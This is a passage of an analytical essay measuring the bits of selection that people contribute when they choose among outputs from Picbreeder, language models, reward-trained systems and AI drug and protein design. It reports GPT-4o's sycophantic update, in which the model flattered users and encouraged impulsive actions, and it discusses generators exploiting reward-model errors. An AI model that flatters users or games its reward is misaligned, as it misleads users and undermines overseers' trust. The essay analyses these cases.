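|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The people who bred the skull chose from about 1,100 pictures, while the twenty automated runs generated about 90 million without finding it. Woolley and Stanley attribute the failure to searching for a set target. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a search that rewards resemblance to a skull would discard them. A better way of comparing pictures might make the search worse, because it would reject such ancestors more reliably.

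The Picbreeder users who found the skull weren't looking for it and would have been happy with any of a huge number of interesting pictures, while the automated search could succeed with only one. So their success doesn't show that people are better at reaching a target. Woolley and Stanley report that people who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture were often frustrated, and that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible for a human too.

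The bits are hard to interpret as optimization. Based on the number of options, 74 picks could supply 289 bits, but the users chose the doughnut because they liked it, not because they judged it close to a skull. Measuring optimization power requires a single ranking of the outcomes, and the users' ranking may have changed as they went. Different picks would have led to a different picture, so the result did depend on the users. This is better evidence that they directed the result than that they optimized it.

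A stronger optimizer can reproduce the skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw it using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error. Their network drew the same picture as the Picbreeder network but worked very differently inside. The researchers could follow how both networks built up the image because each part of such a network produces a pattern that people can look at.

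The Picbreeder network had separate parts for separate features, and it handled a regularity such as symmetry once for the whole picture. The trained network split such regularities into pieces and mixed them with unrelated features. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder network could make the skull's mouth open smoothly, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture.

This affects which variations the next user will see when breeding the picture further. People have more reason to continue from a picture whose variations look interesting, so their choices may also favour networks that vary in useful ways. If so, the users improved the future options as well as the picture, and counting bits for the final image leaves out the first improvement.

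In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture and then change it back. Networks from Picbreeder preserved the rest of the picture much better than conventionally trained ones. But the change had to fit the way the network was already organized, and in a simpler test, too large a step broke that organization. Besides sparing the person from looking at long lists, small steps may therefore preserve the structure that makes further steps possible.

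It isn't clear how much of this is due to human choices. Picbreeder lets its networks grow from a few parts, while Kumar and colleagues trained a network with a fixed structure. The way the networks grew could explain some of the difference.

### When an AI does the choosing

Earle and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by running a copy of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the choices. These models take in both pictures and text. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions of 20 rounds, and the models could branch from earlier pictures as people had done. The researchers told the models to breed pictures that resembled familiar objects.

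They scored each collection for how well it matched 1,824 names of common things, how varied it looked, and how varied its subjects were. Higher scores are better.

| Who chose | Match to common things | Visual variety | Variety of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| AI | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| AI, with random picks within each session | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
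| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

When the AI chose where to start but the picks within a session were random, the match to common things rose only from 0.080 to 0.082. When the AI also made those picks, the match reached 0.087. Most of the improvement came from repeated small choices, which supports the idea that choices add up. But an AI made these choices, so the many bits a Picbreeder user supplies don't have to come from a human.

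The AI was still a worse user than the scores suggest. Earle and colleagues found the human pictures sharper and more evocative, and thought people made bolder leaps from one published picture to the next. The AI often published dozens of nearly identical pictures. Giving it 1,000 different personalities, such as "a meticulous watchmaker", made the collection more varied, but 10 to 20 percent of the pictures were then uninterpretable patterns. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

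Replacing a quarter of the AI's picks with random ones made the collection more varied, and it matched common things about as well as before. Consistency helps a selector move towards one goal, but a selector that is too consistent can get stuck on a favourite. Some inconsistency was useful here because the collection was meant to contain many kinds of picture.

Earle and colleagues also examined a picture of a skull that an AI had bred by making the choices a human user would normally make. Changing connections in the network that produced the picture altered it fairly smoothly, though no single connection opened the mouth or closed an eye. Some of the good organization that Kumar and colleagues found therefore seems to come from breeding itself, whether a person or an AI makes the choices.

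### Growing text by branching

Writers can choose in rounds too. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an early version of Loom, an interface that displays a language model's continuations as a branching tree. It used GPT-3, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, so drawing from these probabilities several times gives several continuations of the same passage.

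Five test users of Reynolds and McDonell's program wrote stories that ran to the equivalent of thousands of pages. Reynolds and McDonell found that a person could get coherent and interesting passages through selection alone. They also found that the value of a choice depends on where the text branches. When the model gives one next word a probability above 99 percent, forcing it to branch only produces nonsense, so they had the program branch where several continuations were plausible.

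A writer who picks one of four continuations every 50 words supplies 2 bits each time, measured by the number of options. An 80,000-word novel would take 1,600 picks, or 3,200 bits. If each word carries about 4 bits of information given the words before it, the whole novel contains about 320,000 bits, so the writer supplies 1 percent. But most of the other bits come from random draws, which fill in details without serving any goal. The model makes the sentences fluent, but only the writer's picks consistently favour one kind of story.

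*Cyborgism* proposes teams in which only the human steers, keeping track of the goals and the long-term thread while the model generates text. A model that drifts and varies wildly makes a poor assistant when it works alone, but its variation is valuable to someone who can discard the failures and keep the best result. Small changes to the text can also send such a model in very different directions, so an early pick can affect much of the story even though it supplies only 2 bits.

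*Cyborgism* uses the example of a missile to illustrate the danger of giving up this role. A better shape makes the missile more accurate but leaves all the aiming to the person who fires it. An onboard computer that corrects the course improves accuracy further by taking over some of the steering. Language models can similarly take over steering when developers train them to pursue a task without help.

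Reynolds and McDonell found that when an interface made generating text easy and editing it hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model produced. Poor design could also make the work feel less like their own. Reynolds and McDonell therefore added ways to rewrite passages, move them and join separate branches, so that users could do more than choose among the model's proposals.

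Most people now use preference-trained models, which are harder to steer by selection. *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions models that won't write unrhymed poems. A writer who keeps picking the least rhymed draft from such a model may make no progress, because each new set of drafts rhymes.

But users of current chatbots and image generators can also say what they want changed. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* estimates that a short prompt can supply as many bits as ten rounds of picking. A person who writes a short instruction in every round can therefore supply far more bits than one who only picks, as long as the model follows the instructions and keeps the earlier changes.

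## Does training an AI on human choices count as human selection?

A writer who wants unrhymed poems has trouble getting them from a preference-trained model because other people's earlier choices have shaped what it proposes. People who argue that the AI does most of the optimizing credit the generator with all the optimization before the final pick. If training passes human choices on to the generator, some of that credit may belong to the people who made them.

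### From comparisons to a generator

Developers usually begin preference training with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good answers. The training then has three steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, the reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that a person prefers the first answer.
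3. The generator writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these answers.

The third step usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator, so the aim is to maximize

average reward − λ × KL(trained generator from original generator)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training improves its odds against the other by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1, and by a factor of 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

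The survey *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) also explains direct preference optimization, a shortcut that lets developers fit the generator directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. This works because the solution ties each reward to a ratio of two probabilities.

### Choosing once for many proposals

Developers could instead leave the generator unchanged and use the reward model for best-of-k selection, but they would have to repeat this search for every request. In the survey's words, further training "amortizes this computation into the generator's weights", which means spreading it over many uses. One can say the same of human selection, because people choose once and training applies their choices to every later proposal.

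Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, showed how to do this for best-of-k selection by training a language model to produce in a single draw what picking the best of k answers would have produced. If there are no ties, the best-of-k formula implies that an answer that beats a share u of the generator's output should become k·u^(k−1) times as likely as before. This target is also the ideal solution to the preference-training problem when the reward is the logarithm of u and λ is 1/(k−1), so picking from a longer list is equivalent to training with a weaker penalty.

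The procedure can also be repeated. Picking the best of k answers from a generator that already produces best-of-k answers is the same as picking the best of k² from the original. Sessa and colleagues therefore trained in rounds with k = 2. If each round reproduced best-of-2 selection exactly, ten rounds would match picking the best of 1,024 answers from the original generator.

Suppose an engineer has picked the best of four brackets on many past jobs, and the firm trains its program to return directly what the engineer would have picked. On the next job the engineer again picks the best of four. The result is now equivalent to the best of 16 from the old program, a divergence of 2.65 bits. The new pick supplies 0.92 of these bits and the training supplies 1.73. Under ordinary accounting, the 1.73 bits count as the program's because they were there before the engineer chose. If amortized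 choices count as human selection, the engineer's contribution is the full 2.65 bits, nearly three times as much, with no extra work on this job.

In *BOND*, however, a reward model did the picking. Human choices could affect the result only through what that model had learned from them.

### How much information the choices carry

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a million comparisons carry at most a million bits. Human error lowers this figure. If raters pick the better answer three-quarters of the time, each comparison carries about 0.19 bits, and a million carry about 190,000.

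Research datasets are often smaller than this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used 100,000 comparisons, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used up to 300,000. In both, a large reward model stood in for people, whose judgments are expensive to collect. Gwern's 9,000 Midjourney ratings are far fewer, but they all came from the person who would use the result.

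A model trained on a million one-bit comparisons that answers a billion requests has received a thousandth of a bit of human choice per answer, but each answer can reflect more selection than that, because applying information doesn't use it up. Suppose that half of the brackets a program designs are slender, and that a single comparison teaches it to make only slender ones. Every later bracket then carries one bit of selection, so a thousand brackets carry a thousand bits. That total measures how much difference the choice made, even though the person gave the program only one bit of information.

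Reinforcement learning on tasks with a pass-or-fail test has the same limit of one bit per attempt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with learning to predict text, which yields about 3 bits per token (a word or part of a word) for most of training. A single attempt can take more than 10,000 tokens on a hard reasoning problem and perhaps a million on a long software task. An attempt yields the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90 percent, it yields 0.47 bits.

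By the same estimates, GPT-4 learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or some 30 trillion bits, which is 30 million times as much as a million comparisons could carry. People wrote most text of this kind, so the generator's knowledge comes largely from them, but they weren't choosing among its proposals when they wrote it.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the limit of one bit per attempt to training runs. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, could supply at most 320,000 bits. The 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, could supply at most 5.3 million bits. Both runs used an automatic check of the answer to judge each attempt.

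Such small amounts of information can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, proposes that nearly every bit from a reward is about success at the task, while most bits from predicting text are about details that hardly affect that success. On this account, reinforcement learning works only on a model that can already do the task some of the time.

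An experiment in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning was allowed to change only 13 numbers (208 bits) in a model with more than seven billion. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83 percent. The gain depends on the set-up, since in another of the paper's comparisons the same model started at 88.2 percent and reached 91.8. The model may also have seen similar problems in its original training.

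An arithmetic course wouldn't fit in 208 bits, so the model must already have had the skill. This supports both sides of the argument about credit, because the generator supplied nearly everything needed to solve the problems, but a tiny amount of feedback determined whether it used that skill.

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much selection a set of comparisons can support. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even a generator that made perfect use of them could do no better than return the best of 2M. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, then

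gain over the original generator ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the divergence from the original generator in nats, and p is the share of all answers that suit a particular request. The table assumes the most favourable case, in which every answer suits every request (p = 1).

| Comparisons | Divergence they can support, bits per answer | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 3.9σ |
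| 1 million | 21 | 5.4σ |
| 1 billion | 31 | 6.5σ |

A million comparisons can therefore support about 20 bits for every answer, ten times the engineer's 2 bits. Matching the number of bits supplied by the bracket program's search would take a billion comparisons.

The derivation assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to the others', although a real reward model can learn general lessons, such as that people dislike repetition. Still, the formula predicted the experimental results well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

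### Other people's choices

The people who compared the answers during training are usually not the person who now needs an answer. As with the program's inaccurate score, the engineer gets only part of the improvement that the raters would see. If the engineer's taste has a correlation of 0.5 with theirs, the engineer gets half of it, and if the tastes are unrelated, the engineer gets none. If the tastes conflict, the engineer has to use the current choice to undo some of the raters' selection.

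The raters also made their choices without knowing what the engineer wants today. If the pump now needs a bulkier bracket, the trained program will keep proposing the old kind until somebody changes the instructions or retrains it. So past choices can be human selection without giving the present user more control. This objection applies only partly to Gwern's ratings, because Gwern was both the rater and the user, though tastes can change.

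Pooling many people's choices can also produce a preference that none of them has. Suppose half of the raters like slender brackets and dislike bulky ones, and the other half have the opposite taste. All of them like medium brackets nearly as much as their favourite kind, so they choose their favourite over a medium bracket only 60 percent of the time, and a medium bracket over the kind they dislike 90 percent of the time. Medium brackets then win 65 percent of their comparisons with either other kind, so the reward model scores them highest even though no rater likes them best.

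If the program originally makes all three kinds equally often, training with λ = 0.1 makes more than 99 percent of its brackets medium. The chance that a list of four includes an engineer's favourite kind falls from 80 percent to less than 1 percent.

This would be a sensible compromise if everybody had to share one bracket. But the program can give different brackets to different engineers, so pooling their choices needlessly discards the differences in what they prefer. Training a separate reward for each person would preserve those differences but leave far fewer comparisons to learn each reward from.

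### Pushing too hard on a learned score

A reward model also makes mistakes, and a generator that optimizes its score can exploit them. Gao and colleagues measured this *overoptimization* in 2022. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of what people wanted, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

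For best-of-k selection, the true score followed the formula

gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the formula using lists of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for lists of up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that value, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 5 nats, or the best of about 400 answers, the whole gain would be gone by 20 nats.

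Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a longer list would still have helped a little. The fall suggests rare, huge errors, like the simulation fault that makes a few brackets appear impossibly strong.

Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator worked no better than stopping training early.

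Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula from the 2022 work also describes methods that train directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the truth.

More recent work examines how much optimization is safe. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived implies that the divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the length of the list by a cautious estimate of its benefit, which gives a statistical guarantee against doing worse than the generator without selection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions,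 a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective will end in catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

Past the peak, the divergence keeps growing, but the extra selection favours the reward model's mistakes, so those bits of selection shouldn't be credited to the people who made the comparisons. The experiments on the peak used other models in place of people, so we can't infer from them where the peak lies for human preferences.

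### Learning from users while they work

Companies can also collect choices from the people who use a system. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

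OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, it's unclear from this case how much the ratings contributed.

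The ratings came from real users, and users in a small trial before the release seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable trial and released it. A thumbs-up records that a person liked an answer at the time, which is a poor guide to whether the advice was good for them. OpenAI's staff, rather than its users, also chose how much weight to give the ratings relative to the other rewards.

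Coding assistants get feedback more directly, because programmers accept or reject each suggestion as they work. GitHub first tuned Copilot to maximize its acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to measure how much of the accepted text programmers kept.

The code editor Cursor retrains its suggestion model, Tab, throughout the day on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to show nothing when p is below 25 percent. Tab handles more than 400 million requests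 a day, and Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next.

The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The improvement came almost entirely from having fewer suggestions to reject. If the old acceptance rate was 25 percent, for example, rejections fell by about 28 percent. The model had taken over some of the rejecting that programmers used to do, which is a simple case of amortized selection.

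Cursor has also used this approach for Composer, a model that edits code on request, producing a new version about every five hours. In a test with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and replies expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 percent.

Frequent retraining on users' decisions narrows the gap between the raters and the present user, but it still pools everyone's choices. A programmer who rejects a suggestion keeps it out of their own code immediately, but when the next version of the model is trained, that rejection is combined with the decisions of all the other users, many of whom may have wanted something else.

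## What do designers and chemists contribute when they choose among computed solutions?

Engineers and chemists have to produce a physical thing, so their candidates go through several rounds of selection. Software discards most of them, people reject others that would be too hard to make, and a laboratory test may eliminate much of the rest. When a model suggests code, the programmer's decision to accept or reject a line is usually the only selection between the model's output and the finished text.

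If n candidates enter a stage and m survive it, the stage supplies at most log2(n/m) bits by the option count.

### A seat bracket at General Motors

In generative design, engineers tell a program where a part has to attach, what loads it must carry, and which materials, manufacturing methods and costs are acceptable. The program then produces many shapes that meet these requirements, typically by simulating the stress in the part and removing material that carries little of it.

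General Motors tried this in 2018 on a seat bracket, the part that fastens seat belts to seats and seats to the floor. Autodesk, which makes the software, says engineers from the two companies set the connection points, strength and mass. The software returned more than 150 valid designs, and the engineers chose one. Choosing one of 150 supplies at most 7.2 bits if measured by the number of options, or 5.8 bits if measured by KL divergence. Near-duplicates would lower both figures.

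The new bracket is 40 percent lighter and 20 percent stronger than the old one. But the old bracket was eight pieces welded together, and the new one is a single piece of 3D-printed stainless steel. Autodesk's *Driving a lighter, more efficient future of automotive part design* explains that mills and moulds can make only simple shapes, so the decision to print the part made most of the software's designs possible. The gains over the old bracket therefore came partly from the new manufacturing method, not only from the search. A fairer comparison would be with the best one-piece printed bracket that the engineers could have drawn themselves.

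Autodesk says that no human alone could have conceived the bracket's structure, which supports the claim that the search did most of the optimizing. Kevin Quinn, a director at General Motors, went further, saying that neither the computer nor the engineer could produce such designs without the other. Neither statement is a measurement, and both companies were promoting the technology at the time.

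Autodesk also says the software evaluates all possible permutations of a design and recommends an optimal one, which can't be literally true. A block of steel divided into 100,000 cells, each either solid or empty, has 2^100,000 possible shapes. There is also no single optimal design, because lightness, strength and low cost trade off against one another, and somebody has to decide how much strength to give up to save a gram.

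### Two molecules from Insilico

Better numbers are available for drug discovery, because chemists usually record how many molecules they consider at each stage. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, published an early example in 2019. *Deep learning enables rapid identification of potent DDR1 kinase inhibitors*, by Zhavoronkov, Ivanenkov and colleagues, describes a search for a molecule that blocks DDR1, an enzyme involved in the scarring of organs. Their program proposed 30,000 structures. Software filters and a partly random sample reduced these to 40, and the researchers chose six to make, mainly for ease of synthesis. Four of the six blocked the enzyme in a test tube, two of those also worked in cells, and the researchers tested one in mice.

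The cut from 30,000 molecules to 40 accounts for 9.6 bits. The researchers' choice of six added 2.7 bits, the tests on the enzyme and on cells 1.6, and the choice of one molecule for the mice one more. People therefore did about a quarter of the narrowing, measured in bits. Their share would fall to 2 percent if the count started from all drug-like molecules, which chemists often put at around 10^60, although nobody would have considered making most of them.

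The program also benefited a good deal from the work of earlier chemists. Walters and Murcko (2020) pointed out in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry* that the best of the new molecules closely resembles ponatinib, an approved cancer drug that also blocks DDR1. A program that starts near a known drug builds on the choices chemists made in selecting that drug.

Insilico's later drug rentosertib has gone much further. It blocks TNIK, a protein that Insilico's software identified as a promising target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company made and tested fewer than 80 molecules before choosing a candidate. Choosing one molecule from that many supplies at most 6.3 bits, but we can't neatly divide those bits between people and tests, because chemists used each set of results to decide what to make next. The process was closer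 to breeding than to a single pick from a list of 80.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. The trial was mainly a test of safety, with only about 18 patients in each group, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap.

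Clinical trials supply few bits of selection. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, calculated that 7.9 percent of the drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 were eventually approved. Passing every trial therefore amounts to about 3.7 bits, roughly as much as picking one of 13 options. The trials take years and are expensive, but more computing on the earlier scores would not replace them, because the trials measure effects on patients that those scores predict badly.

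Clinical trials contribute only a few bits of information to drug discovery, but those bits are valuable because no earlier stage could supply them. A person's choice among computed solutions can be valuable for the same reason, if the person has information the software lacks.

### The laboratory as a selector

In protein design, laboratory tests often eliminate more candidates than any person does. The usual task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, because many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it.

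OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs sent to the laboratory, 35 bound their targets, including at least one for each target, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

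Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) passed the test, so it supplied log2(322/35), or 3.2 bits. Because the test has a fixed pass-or-fail threshold, this is also the exact KL divergence between the designs that bound and those that GPT-6.2 and its helpers sent in. Keeping only the tightest of the 35 binders would add up to 5.1 bits.

These 3.2 bits are only slightly more than the 2 bits an engineer contributes by picking one of four brackets, but by the substitution test they matter far more. Replacing the engineer with a die roll would do little harm, whereas replacing the laboratory with one would cut the chance of ending up with a working binder from nearly 100 percent to 11 percent.

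The laboratory adds less information when more of the designs already work. OpenAI's second experiment started from antibodies and nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) that were known to bind, and GPT-6 rewrote parts of their sequences. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies, 128 bound, so the test supplied 0.5 bits. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound, which is 0.6 bits. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a 19 percent success rate for new binders, so testing them supplied 2.4 bits. 凤凰网科技 uses the 19 percent figure to argue that GPT-6 still trails specialized models, though the two experiments weren't a controlled comparison. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion.

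### A project in which nobody picked

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a larger experiment the company ran with its Claude models. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 bound, and at least one design worked for 14 of the targets.

People chose the targets and gave Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. Claude decided where on each target a binder should attach, ran specialized models to generate shapes and sequences, improved the designs over several cycles and screened them by computer. It had up to 48 hours for a set of targets, or 24 hours when a run dealt with one target at a time. Staff approved requests for network access, kept the machines running and ordered the finished designs from the laboratories, but they gave no scientific guidance once a run had started.

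By the option count, the people in this project supplied zero bits at the final stage, because they sent the laboratory every design Claude had selected. The laboratory's tests supplied 1.9 bits. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, quotes the testing company's finding that cells successfully produced 95 percent of the designs. Production in cells therefore accounts for only 0.07 of the 1.9 bits, and the binding test accounts for the other 1.8.

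As designs improve, the generator does more of the selection and the laboratory does less. In an earlier public competition to design binders for RBX1, a protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, 3.7 percent of the entries worked. When Claude's Mythos Preview model worked on RBX1 alone, 40 percent of its designs succeeded. The selection left to the laboratory fell from 4.8 bits to 1.3, and the generator did the other 3.4. If every design has the same independent chance of success, a researcher would have to test 80 designs at the competition's rate, but only six at Claude's, to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one binder.

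However, laboratory tests can select a binder only if there is one among the designs. The tests worked as intended but confirmed none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a large bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold on to. A success rate above about 3 percent would probably have produced at least one binder, so finding one among designs like these would take at least 5 bits of selection and more designs to select from.

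No human picked among the designs in this case. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, finds much of the human contribution in the prompt, which explains how to run a design campaign: which tools to use and when, how designs tend to fail, how to filter them and which scores to trust. He also stresses that Claude got its results by coordinating specialized models that protein designers already use every day.

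At 3 bits per token, the rate used for ordinary text in the earlier comparison of training methods, a 30,000-token prompt could contain about 90,000 bits, far more than anyone could supply by picking among designs. But most of these bits may have made no difference, since Claude could also read papers on protein design and might have worked out much of the advice by itself. Running the same campaign with a one-line prompt would show how much the advice helped. If the success rate dropped from 35 to 12 percent, for example, the prompt would have supplied about 1.5 bits of selection to each design.

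Anthropic released the prompt, so the next user can benefit from it without writing or understanding it. Like making the choices used in preference training, writing the prompt is work that people do once and a machine applies many times. The result therefore depends on human expertise, but not necessarily that of the person in charge of the project.

### What five beginners did

A second project with Claude comes close to that situation. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) describes how five people from an investment research firm, three of them with no science background, budgeted $200,000 to find out whether AI could create a new drug-like protein for them. They planned to leave as much as possible to the model and only review its output and encourage it.

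Their first prompt, a request to rank possible targets, triggered Claude's safeguards against biological misuse. They arranged to work at Anthropic's offices with an internal research model instead. In one session they chose a target and started the design work, and in another they reviewed the results. Overnight, the model split the job among more than 300 sub-agents and produced a set of protein designs, which it sent to a laboratory at the group's direction.

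Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) reports that the human input was one prompt and four follow-ups, and that 211 designs were tested. Citrini acknowledges that the group had no chance of designing a working molecule without AI. Many other people could have written the five messages, but without Claude there would have been no designs.

But those other people would probably not have chosen scorpion venom. The group contributed by wanting a new protein, paying for it and helping to decide what it should attach to. Even the messages are weak evidence of what beginners can do alone, because Citrini developed them with Anthropic, whose staff know far more about prompting the model than an ordinary customer does.

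Adaptyv, a company that tested the designs in both projects, describes the work as three layers: general models that interpret a scientific goal and plan the campaign, specialized models that design the proteins, and automated laboratories that measure them. People appear in this description only at the start, as the source of the goal.

### Choosing which hypotheses to test

In other laboratories, scientists still decide which of an AI's ideas to test. With AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating Gemini models that Google introduced in 2025, the scientist first states the research question. The system then generates hypotheses, criticizes them and ranks them in a tournament, and the scientist chooses which to test.

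In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used the AI system to look for existing drugs that might reduce liver scarring. The system suggested three kinds of drug, and Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, picked two further targets from his own knowledge of the field. In tests on small clumps of human liver tissue, two of the system's three suggestions reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. The result is striking, but the sample is tiny. If two of the five candidates were going to work, both would be among the system's three by chance 30 percent of the time.

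In another test, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a puzzle they had solved but not yet published. It returned five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first. A scientist who had no reason to prefer any of the five would have needed experiments to supply the 2.3 bits of information that identify the correct one. Here the system's ranking supplied them. The researchers contributed the question, which came out of years of laboratory work on these pieces of DNA.

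### The cuts side by side

The table shows the cuts for which numbers exist. It leaves out the generators' own searches, because their size in bits depends on the baseline.

| Project | Cut | Who or what made it | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors bracket | 150 designs to 1 | Engineers | 7.2 |
| DDR1 molecule | 30,000 structures to 40 | Software filters and sampling | 9.6 |
| DDR1 molecule | 40 structures to 6 | Researchers | 2.7 |
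| DDR1 molecule | 6 molecules to 2 | Tests on the enzyme and on cells | 1.6 |
| DDR1 molecule | 2 molecules to 1 | Researchers | 1.0 |
| Rentosertib | About 80 molecules to 1 | Chemists and tests together | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.2 binders | 322 designs to 35 | Laboratory test | 3.2 |
| Claude binders, 15 targets | 1,320 designs to 354 | Laboratory test | 1.9 |
| Co-scientist, liver scarring | 3 kinds of drug to 2 | Test on liver tissue | 0.6 |

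The table supports the argument that people add only a few bits by picking. The largest human cut is 7.2 bits, and in the two newest projects people made no cut among the finished designs. But the table counts every human cut at its full nominal value, as if the people had picked the best candidates. Full value is justified for a laboratory test, because the surviving proteins did bind, but it is justified for a chemist's cut only if chemists can tell good molecules from bad ones.

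### How consistently chemists choose

Chemists should at least agree with one another, and with themselves on another day. Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram tested this at a drug company in 2004, in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*. Thirteen chemists reviewed lists of about 2,000 compounds and rejected any they considered unsuitable. Each list included the same 250 compounds, all of which a very experienced colleague had already rejected. The chemists were quite inconsistent about which compounds they rejected.

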